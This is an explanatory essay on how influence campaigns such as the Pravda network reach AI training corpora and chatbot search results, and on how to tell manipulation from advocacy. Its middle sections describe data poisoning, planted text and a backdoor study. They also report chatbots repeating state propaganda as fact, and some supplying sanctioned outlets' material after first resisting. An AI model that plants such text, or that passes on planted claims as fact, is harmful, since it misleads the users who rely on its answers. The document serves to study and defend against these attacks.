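# Telling advocacy from manipulation when choosing the web content that AI models learn from

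## How does web content reach a model, and where can a developer intervene?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. It learns to do this mostly during pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, from a very large collection of documents called the training corpus. Much of that text comes from the public web. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta decide which web pages to include and how heavily each one counts, and those decisions affect what the finished model knows and which claims it repeats.

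Influence campaigns, meaning organised efforts to change what an audience believes or does, now publish pages with AI models in mind. A well-known example is the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. Its operators almost certainly want to shape the answers of certain models, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). A developer can downweight such pages, or make them count for less in training, by removing them, sampling them less often or limiting their copies. Deciding which pages to downweight is hard because the web is also full of advocacy, meaning open or private efforts to win support for a view, some of it organised and paid. People on both sides of a dispute also tend to describe their own pages as corrections of the other side's misinformation.

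### From a web page to a training corpus

Few developers publish every step of how they build a corpus. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the steps for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the institute's Olmo 3 models. The steps below show what would have happened to an English-language article published on a small website in early 2024.

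First, a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, has to fetch the page. Dolma 3 relies mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use and that releases roughly 2 billion items in each monthly crawl. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to specify which parts of a site crawlers may visit, and a sitemap to list the addresses to collect. The way a site is built therefore affects which campaigns enter the archive before any developer looks at the data. The Pravda network's setup makes bulk collection easy, and DFRLab found that its English-language site went from 37 archived articles in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, accidentally made its pages hard to collect. Their text appears only after a browser runs a script, which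 Common Crawl's crawler does not do, so the archive holds the pages without their text. Paid press releases on the same sites load normally and did get in.

The institute took 104 of these crawls, 252.6 billion documents in all, and extracted the readable text from the page code. It then checked each address against a blocklist, which would have removed the article if it came from a known spam or adult site. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier corpus, reports a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a further check that scored each address for suspicious words. A developer could exclude a known campaign at this stage with little effort by adding its domains to the list. This would remove everything on those domains, regardless of content, and would miss any new domain the campaign used until someone added it.

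Next the institute dropped documents that were too short, too long or repetitive, had too many symbols, or contained common spam phrases. It then used a language classifier to keep only English documents. In FineWeb, a comparable open corpus, about 40% of documents pass the English test, according to *FineWeb2* (2025). In building Dolma 3, the institute removed 84.6% of the documents with the blocklist, these rules and the language test, which left 38.8 billion.

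Most of those were copies. Removing exact duplicates cut the pool by 67%, and removing near-duplicates, such as one article on several sites with different headers, cut the remainder by another 23%. The institute kept the most recently crawled version from each group of near-duplicates. This step affects campaigns considerably, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. If an operator posts the same article on fifty domains, only one copy should end up in the corpus, but if the operator uses AI to rewrite it fifty times, all fifty versions may well remain. *Olmo 3* describes removing duplicates across all crawls at once, whereas *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes removing them within each of 96 crawls separately, so a page that stays online for years can enter FineWeb many times.

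A further pass removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more from within documents, keeping at least one copy of each in the corpus. This mostly removes menus and boilerplate, but it could also remove a long standard footer stating who funds a site, making it harder to check the corpus later for hidden sponsorship.

The article, if it was still there, now got two labels. One classifier assigned it to one of 24 topics, such as "Politics". Another gave it a quality score, which measured how closely it resembled a helpful explanation. That classifier was trained on chatbot conversations, instruction-and-answer pairs and plain-language explanations from a Reddit forum as positive examples, and ordinary web text as negative examples. Polished propaganda could therefore score higher than an honest but rambling local blog.

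Finally, the institute decided how much of each topic to use. It trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested them on tasks such as mathematics, coding and question answering, and picked the mixture it predicted would do best. That mixture sharply raised the share of science, mathematics, technology and software pages, which left a smaller share for the other topics combined. Within each topic, better-scoring pages got more copies. In one example from the paper, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times.

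The final mix contains about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those at the start, and they supply 76% of its text. The documents removed were largely duplicates or in other languages. Still, every stage involves a choice about which pages to keep, and *Olmo 3* describes no stage that checks whether a page is true or who paid for it.

### What halving a source's weight does

A developer can downweight content at almost any of these points. A blocklist either excludes content entirely or leaves it alone. Duplicate removal can limit the number of copies, and the quality step can move a page into a lower tier. Sampling weights, which the developer sets at the end, are the most adjustable option.

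Say that one source supplies 2% of the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and the developer halves its weight. The source now counts for 1 part where it used to count for 2, and everything else still counts for 98. The total is 99 parts, so the developer divides by 99 to make the shares add up to 100% again:

- the downweighted source: 1 / 99 ≈ 1.01%
- everything else: 98 / 99 ≈ 98.99%

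In a training run of one trillion tokens, the source drops from 20 billion tokens to about 10.1 billion, and the other 9.9 billion go proportionally to the rest of the corpus. A source that had 10% now has about 10.1%. The corpus as a whole barely changes, but the change can be large on a particular subject. Suppose the first source argues one side of a dispute and a second source, which also started with 2%, argues the other. The second rises to about 2.02%, so it now has twice the first source's share.

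The weights also multiply. If the source's pages are in the top quality tier and appear seven times each, halving the source's weight still leaves an average of 3.5 appearances per page, compared with one for an ordinary page.

Real campaigns are far smaller than 2%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of the Dolma 3 mix, and 40,000 Pravda articles would be about 0.002% of a single Common Crawl release. Even a share this small can include much of the text that exists on an obscure subject.

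### Learning a page and looking it up

After pretraining, developers use example responses and feedback to shape how the model behaves, a stage called post-training. They select sources at this stage too. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling firm Surge AI, that listed which sites contract workers should use or avoid while helping to refine Anthropic's Claude.

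Post-training does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose pretraining text contained different portrayals of AI systems, some well-behaved and some not, still behaved differently from one another after two standard kinds of post-training. The experiment was about AI conduct, not wars or elections, so it is only indirect evidence here, but it counts against the idea that a developer can include all web content in pretraining and correct the model later.

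Many chatbots also retrieve web pages when a user asks a question, and the model reads those pages without learning from them permanently. A developer who distrusts a site can stop retrieving it the same day. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked chatbots for material from RT and Sputnik, Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), only Meta AI refused, which at least shows that refusal is technically possible. Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but supplied the material after repeated requests.

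The Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a search mostly returns sites built to fill the void. The brief suggests a regularly updated exclusion list of sites tied to hostile states. But if blocking those sites removes the only pages on a topic, the model may fall back on whatever it learned in training.

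What a model has learned from its training corpus is much harder to remove. DFRLab calls a full and very expensive retraining the only fix. This is probably a little too strong, since post-training can change how a model answers even where it leaves traces of the earlier learning. Still, a mistake in the corpus can last as long as the model does, whereas a developer can correct a mistake in retrieval by editing a list.

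Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a model was trained on a given page. DFRLab gave an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening sentence of known articles and checked whether it continued them. The model completed, almost word for word, an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. The same method recovered nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although nearly 10,000 of its pages had been archived. Meta filters its data and may have removed those pages, but the model could also have learned from them without being able to recite them.

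### Two pages about a mine

Suppose a company wants to dig a lithium mine outside a small town. One web page, "Six false claims about the mine and your water", argues that the wells are safe and disputes the opponents' claims. Another, "What the mining company gets wrong about your water", argues that the wells are in danger and disputes the company's claims. Both pages are written in fluent English, have footnotes and are of similar length. The steps that produced Dolma 3 would treat them similarly.

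Suppose that a public relations firm wrote one of the pages in the name of a residents' group that does not exist. A developer who found this out would have a reason to downweight that page without settling any question about the wells. The developer would suspect manipulation, which is influence that works through a fault in how it reaches its target, such as hiding who is speaking, though the exact definition is disputed. If a hydrologist checked the figures and found that one page had them badly wrong, the developer would also have a reason to downweight that page, but would have to trust the hydrologist. The two reasons can conflict, because the page from the invented residents' group might be right about the water.

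A developer applying a test of conduct judges a page by how it came to be published, including whether someone concealed its author, coordinated it with apparently separate sites, or paid for it. With a test of content, the developer judges what the page says by its accuracy, its publisher's reputation for accuracy, or its subject.

### What developers say about their own filters

The leading developers have not made public how they would handle the two pages. The obvious place to look is the summaries of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that EU law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish such a summary using an official template.

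OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawler, GPTBot, among the sources. It mentions filtering for quality and safety, removing duplicates, reducing personal information and screening out illegal content. OpenAI also uses a US government list of notorious piracy markets as a signal for excluding sites, so an outside body's list already influences its corpus. The summary does not mention influence campaigns, propaganda or coordinated publishing, though "safety", which it does not define, might cover them.

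Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as measures against illegal content. In its reports on three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) names only "deduplication and classification" as filtering methods, without saying what it classifies.

This silence is only weak evidence that the two companies don't filter for influence campaigns. The EU template has fields for copyright and illegal content, but none specifically for influence campaigns. Both companies marked the optional field for anything else about data processing as not applicable. Either company may filter for influence campaigns and have chosen not to say so, perhaps to avoid helping the campaigns adapt.

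The summaries are generally thin. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider listed the specific websites it crawls and that most did not say which Common Crawl releases they used. An outsider therefore cannot check whether a particular campaign's pages were in the starting pool. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Several small developers with open corpora get As, so detailed disclosure is feasible, at least for them. A California disclosure law has not helped much so far. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad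 descriptions.

Developers can screen a whole corpus for a particular kind of content. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described an experiment in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The most accurate classifier used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was too expensive to run on everything, so the researchers scanned the entire corpus with a much smaller model that did nearly as well (0.94 against 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no missed documents and no false alarms). Influence campaigns would be harder to detect than weapons information, which is in the text itself, because the text of a page like the one about the mine need not reveal that the residents' group behind it does not exist.

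## Do influence campaigns change what models say?

Governments that control their own press have very probably changed what AI models say, especially in languages where independent reporting is scarce. There is much less evidence that covert campaigns such as the Pravda network have done so. Most of that evidence concerns pages that chatbots look up while answering, and only a little concerns pages that models learned from.

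These two routes need separate evidence. To show that a campaign works through training, researchers have to find its text in a training corpus, show that training on such text shifts a model's answers, and find the same shift in models people use. An audit of chatbots that search the web can show only that a campaign's pages reach users today.

### Campaign text in the corpora

Researchers call seeding the web with false claims to influence chatbots "LLM grooming". The best-documented example is the Moscow-based Pravda network, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 3.6 million articles that the network published in 2024, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Meduza also cites the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, which concluded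 that the network's main goal was probably to manipulate AI systems rather than to reach human readers.

DFRLab found some of that output in Common Crawl, but this doesn't mean that any model learned from it. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, which has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, and the network published most of its articles after that. DFRLab had no newer open model large enough to repeat the test on.

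All the propaganda that Llama could recite came from state broadcasters: the RT article on biological laboratories and a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state channel, about a documentary on the Iraq War. It recited nothing from the covert Doppelgänger site. So state propaganda can get through a large developer's filters, but a handful of recited articles isn't enough to tell how often it does, or whether it alters the model's other answers.

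State media that publish under their own names are a much larger presence. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control each one, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. In the English corpus, the share of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

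That rise is small as a share of all English pages. Controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of those pages in 2013 to about 0.18% in 2025, while state media of every kind fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. The jump to 93% came after late 2024, when many independent outlets began to block crawlers and their pages fell several-fold. The label "controlled" describes who runs an outlet, not whether its reports are true. It covers RT, Al Jazeera and, since a reclassification in 2025, Voice of America.

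The shares are very different in smaller languages. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and in both languages nearly three-fifths of those pages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 6.4% of Scottish Gaelic pages, but all of those come from independent public broadcasting, and a developer who removed all state media would lose them too.

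Counting by web address also misses text copied onto other sites. In the six-study paper *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for the text itself. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government, and another 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared these with the roughly 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open corpus that draws on Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared enough five-word sequences that human readers would generally suspect copying.

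About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. The rate for documents about soccer or the weather was close to the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news domains. The rest had spread to other parts of the Chinese web, where a blocklist of state media sites would miss them. This probably helps explain why Li and colleagues, who counted by domain, found that state media made up 0.2% of Chinese pages, although they used a different corpus.

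### Training a model on scripted news

Commercial developers don't disclose their training data in enough detail for anyone to repeat that count, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models indirectly. They picked 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the models supplied the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so their training data very likely included the articles or copies of them.

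To find out what such text does, the team took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen relatively little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

- news that the Chinese government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- a random sample of Chinese web pages that excluded both kinds of news

Each version then went through standard post-training in English. The team asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of the original model. If the extra text made no difference, the new answer would be more favourable about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it was more favourable almost 80% of the time.

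All three sets pushed answers in the same direction, so some of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. But the scripted news had the strongest effect, stronger than other state-controlled news about the same events. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on ordinary web pages still described China as an autocratic state, as the original model did, while the version trained on scripted news described it as a democracy. Answers also shifted in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese.

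The experiment probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in a commercial training run. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* points out that documents influence a model more easily when it was trained on them recently, and the scripted news came at the end of this model's pretraining. In a commercial run, the articles would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

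### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from state media in a similar way, their answers should favour a government more in its own language than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated each pair of answers into the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer was originally in, chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and about half the time on other questions.

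When an AI model was the judge, the gap was wider for larger models: 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Chinese prompts also tended to produce more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea. The same pattern appeared with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

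The last of the six studies covers 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language, with about 134 questions per country. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language tended to favour the people in power, compared with the answers in English. The pattern held when the team used Chinese or Spanish for the comparison, which makes it less likely that hostile coverage in English produced the gap without any influence from state media. Good Authority published a later run with GPT-5.5 on 38 countries, which showed the same pattern.

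This is still a correlation, and the paper acknowledges that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, some of them benign. It is harder to think of a single alternative that would explain the copied text, the completed phrases, the results of the training experiment and the differences between languages.

Waight and colleagues describe the influence as indirect and possibly unintentional, because a government can affect AI models without having them in mind. China's government scripts newspaper articles to sway the public. State outlets publish in bulk, repeat the same phrasing and often leave their pages free to read. Censors remove critical writing, while independent newspapers elsewhere put up paywalls or sue to keep their articles out of training corpora. A developer who collects whatever is freely available therefore gets too much of the state's version. The researchers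 have no evidence that governments have deliberately targeted models, but they expect them to try in future if they are not trying already.

Other institutions can influence models in the same way. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, the team found strong signs that public health communication also shapes models' answers, especially where a language is used mostly in one country. A large influence on a model therefore doesn't show that a source is manipulative, since a health ministry that publishes its vaccine schedule consistently and for free can have one too.

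### Planted text and what post-training leaves of it

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated attempts by outsiders to plant text on web pages, without planting anything on live websites. They estimated that text an outsider tried to plant on a random page from Common Crawl would have about a 0.13% chance, or roughly one in 750, of ending up in a corpus that used Dolma 3's filters. Most attempts would fail, but Common Crawl is so large that the same rate across all of it would affect about twice as many documents as Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3.

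They then trained five small models from scratch, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The planted text promoted one of two comparable names, such as Boeing over Airbus, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. Without this text, the models preferred the promoted name slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that figure in the smallest and largest models.

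| Model and stage | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, before post-training | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 65 million parameters, after post-training | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, before post-training | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, after post-training | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, even the lowest dose of planted text noticeably shifted the largest model. Post-training on ordinary chat and safety examples, which included no planted text, then removed most of the shift. At the highest dose, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the largest. Graf and colleagues scored each pair of names on only 20 test items, so the two or three points that remain in the largest model could well be noise.

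The lowest dose is also larger than it looks. For the largest model, it is about half a million tokens, all from repeated copies of 40 short texts with the same message. The Pravda network's articles cover many subjects, so its dose on any one question is likely to be much lower than its total size suggests.

It is unclear how far this carries over to commercial models. Llama 3.1 405B is about 300 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and the effect may or may not keep shrinking with size. In the experiment by Waight and colleagues, a strong effect remained after post-training. Their model was trained on the state media last and on little other Chinese text. Its post-training was in English, while the questions were in Chinese. Any of these could explain why the results differ. If the language of post-training matters, developers who post-train mostly in English may leave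 more of a campaign's influence in place in other languages.

### Why the 250-document result is about something else

People who warn about propaganda in training corpora often cite the figure of 250 malicious documents. It comes from *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. DFRLab cites the study as showing that as few as 250 such documents can compromise the answers of even very large models.

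As Graf and colleagues note, the study found this for one kind of compromise, called a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt, and then does something different, such as producing nonsense. In the study, the number of documents needed to create a backdoor stayed about the same whatever the size of the model or its corpus.

The probable reason is that when a trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else on the web, the model learns nearly everything about it from those 250 documents, however much other text there is. Pages that promote a belief about the world, however, often compete with pages that contradict it. If 250 pages claim that Russia holds a certain city and 50,000 report that Ukraine does, the model learns from all of them, and a larger corpus would probably contain more of the 50,000.

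The results of Graf and colleagues fit this. The lowest dose for their largest model was roughly 10,000 short texts, many times more than 250. That dose shifted the model's nearly even preference between two companies by eleven points, and post-training removed most of the shift.

A campaign's claims about an obscure subject can face about as little competition as a trigger phrase does, for example if every page about a village comes from that campaign. A small campaign would have the best chance of teaching a model something false about such a subject, but neither Graf and colleagues nor Waight and colleagues tested one.

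### What chatbots repeat when they can search

The best-known figures on Russian propaganda come from audits of chatbots, many of which can search the web. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Meduza wrote in its headline that the network was flooding "training data", but an audit of answers doesn't show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or looked it up.

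Researchers at the universities of Manchester and Bern got a far lower figure a few weeks later. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025. They asked each question from two countries and collected 416 answers, of which 21, or 5%, supported a false claim. Another 8% or so mentioned a Pravda site, usually without endorsing its claims.

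 The two groups overlap slightly, since four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support the false claim.

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from the choice of questions. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and did not publish the full set. They also object that it counted answers in which the chatbot flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated the claim. *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, a NewsGuard page promoting the company's own data as a safeguard, gives another figure of one answer in five, from a test with different false claims.

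Obscure questions matter because they often fall in data voids, topics on which a chatbot can find few reliable pages. Of the 34 citations of Pravda sites in the Manchester and Bern audit, 14 came from questions in NewsGuard's report and 20 from narrow questions that the team had modelled on Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia. Questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations.

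The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap, though. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, and they account for 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from those five questions, the rate would be 13%, well short of 33%. The rest of the difference presumably comes from how each team counted, which chatbots it tested, and which of NewsGuard's questions the second team reused.

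Alyukov and colleagues conclude that information gaps, not grooming, explain most of what they saw. This contrast is too sharp, because a campaign can look for a gap and fill it, or invent a story that nobody else has any reason to cover. They also acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose. McKenzie Sadeghi, a co-author of the NewsGuard report, also describes propaganda that exploits such gaps in *AI and Data Voids* (2025). The audit does show that users are unlikely to see Pravda material unless they ask about something very specific. But it used 13 questions and chatbots that search, so it provides little evidence about what the models learned in training.

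In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) tested models on questions it chose from known data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. Because every question came from a data void, these figures describe a worst case and don't indicate how often an ordinary user would encounter such a claim.

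"Repeated" is also a broad category, and it includes answers that many readers would call good. When the analysts asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral, asked the same question eight times, gave four different kinds of answer, from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. GDI tested only these two models, and it tested what they retrieved rather than what they had learned in training.

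Data voids don't explain everything that chatbots retrieve, either. In *LLM grooming, measured*, written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. They cited these sources most often on well-documented topics, the opposite of what we would expect if data voids were the cause.

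The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations. Most came from Russian state media and institutions operating openly, although the assistants rarely identified them as state-affiliated. The answers were generally factual, and the rate did not rise before the election. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the difference mainly to how the assistants choose sources in each language, not to coordinated interference. When someone asks in Russian about a well-covered subject, ordinary state media seem to influence search results much more than the Pravda network, which has attracted most of the attention.

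Even when a chatbot's answer resembles a campaign's message, the campaign may not be the cause. In March 2026, fake videos showed rock stars, including Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth, criticising Armenia's prime minister. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, later asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised the prime minister, and 11 of 24 answers said yes. One of those answers, from Claude, named the singer Serj Tankian, but the journalists could find no such criticism from him. The model may have picked up a garbled version of the campaign's story, or it may have guessed that a politically outspoken Armenian-American musician had criticised the prime minister.

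In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* ran the same questions with web search on and off, which helps separate what models learned in training from what they find through search. With search on, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English. With search off, the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus answered in English and Romanian that Romania had not annulled the first round of its 2024 presidential election, and in Russian that it had. The Russian answer was correct, so a difference between languages is not by itself a sign of propaganda.

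## What makes influence manipulation rather than advocacy?

A source can change what a model says without manipulating anyone, as a health ministry might by publishing the same vaccine schedule year after year. A developer who wants to downweight manipulation but not ordinary advocacy needs a way to tell them apart. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation and still disagree. The Journal of Practical Ethics planned an issue for September 2026 around a debate between two of them, Robert Noggle and Shlomo Cohen, who had each published a book on manipulation the year before. A developer would look for different things in a source depending on which definition they used.

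### Four definitions and the cases they get wrong

A common idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. A persuader offers reasons that the target can weigh, whereas a subliminal advertisement, if it worked as people imagine, would change behaviour without any weighing. Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) explains why this idea is hard to turn into a definition. A strict definition covers almost nothing, since exaggerating the benefits of a choice to a friend, or making the friend feel guilty about it, doesn't switch off the friend's reasoning. A loose definition, which counts any non-rational influence, covers graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Under the strict definition, nearly no web pages would count as manipulative, while under the loose one, any page with an emotionally affecting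 photograph would.

Noggle himself treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 he argued that mental states have standards: a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he plants false suspicions in Othello. Nagging is a counterexample, because a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what is going on, holds no false belief, and may still give in. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle responds with a broader definition, that manipulation works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. Giving in against your own better judgement counts as a mistake. Whether all pressure works that way is still an open question.

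The trickery account also has to settle whose standards apply. Suppose a campaigner sincerely believes a wrong figure for the arsenic in the town's wells and uses it to frighten the neighbours. Noggle's 1996 version judges this by the campaigner's own standards, under which it is not manipulation because the fear seems justified. Other philosophers prefer objective standards, under which it is manipulation. Werner (2024) argues that an account centred on the influencer has to take into account whether the influencer's beliefs about the target's ideal state are valid. Neither standard is easy for a developer to apply, because the first requires knowing what the campaigner believed and the second requires knowing how much arsenic is in the wells.

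Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), collects cases of manipulation that nobody hides. In one, a father tells his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She may see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In a wartime case, Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to Black American soldiers who defect. The soldiers know the promise is false, and the propagandists know that the soldiers know. The army still withdraws the Black units, because white soldiers can't be sure how their Black comrades will react.

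A defender of the secrecy view can reply that the daughter either couldn't resist the pressure, in which case her father coerced her, or could resist it and simply acted on a bad reason. Either way, he didn't manipulate her. But Klenk points out that the definition then has the odd result that a car salesman who secretly plays on a customer's pride stops being a manipulator when the customer sees through him, although he has done nothing differently. Counting attempts as well as successes would solve this. It would also suit a developer, who can examine a campaign's methods but can't see how each reader reacted. Secrecy also isn't enough to make something manipulation, since a patient may not notice what a nurse does during an operation, yet the nurse isn't manipulating them.

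Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if they want another person to do, think or feel something and don't care whether their method would show that person any reasons for it. The manipulator may know of good reasons but would have used the same method without them. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk renames this "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

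This definition covers the father and the salesman, but it also covers parents who use whatever works to get a small child to bed. Klenk accepts that, because on this account manipulation need not be wrong. That is a drawback for a developer, because calling content manipulative is no longer in itself a reason to downweight it. The definition may also miss cases. Suppose a public relations firm collects the best true arguments that the wells are safe, chooses them because they are good, and publishes them under the name of an invented residents' group. The firm does care about showing readers reasons. Klenk could answer, probably rightly, that inventing the group was a separate act that revealed no reasons, but then the objection is to the false name.

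Cohen doubts that manipulation can be defined by a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. He treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, of which a case can have more or fewer. Anne Barnhill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses, argues that for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. A developer can do this without first settling on a definition.

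### Propaganda that is true and sincere

The philosopher Jason Stanley argues that propaganda can be true and sincere. His example in *How Propaganda Works* (2015) is a non-Muslim politician in the United States who announces that there are Muslims among us. The statement is true, but the politician clearly means it as a warning. According to *Propaganda and Democracy*, a VoegelinView review of the book, Stanley also wants to explain how well-meaning people in the grip of a flawed ideology can produce propaganda without knowing it.

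The book is mainly about what Stanley calls undermining propaganda, an argument that appeals to an ideal to support a goal that tends to undermine it. The example in Stanley (2016) is the American South, whose leaders defended secession in the name of freedom, while a racist ideology hid the contradiction from their audience. Stanley doesn't think all propaganda is bad, and contrasts this kind with "civic rhetoric" that helps repair a democracy.

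Much of this material would pass a fact-check and a check that the author's name is real. To catch it, a developer would have to judge which ideal an argument appeals to and whether the argument's goal would undermine that ideal. In the mining town, the company might appeal to residents' right to decide their own future, while its opponents say the mine would take that future out of their hands. A developer who called the company's argument undermining would be siding with the opponents. Stanley may well have described propaganda correctly, but a developer who wants to stay out of the dispute can't use his account as a filter.

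### Whom does the campaign manipulate when a model reads first?

These definitions mostly describe one person influencing another directly, but a page in a training corpus influences people through a model. The public relations firm publishes its page about the wells under the false name, a crawler copies it, the developer's software keeps it, and a model learns from it. Months later, a woman in the town asks a chatbot about the mine and reads that local residents consider the water safe. In *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, Klenk distinguishes AI systems that pass on influence created by humans from systems that generate it themselves. This case is mostly one of passing on human influence, although the model also generates the wording.

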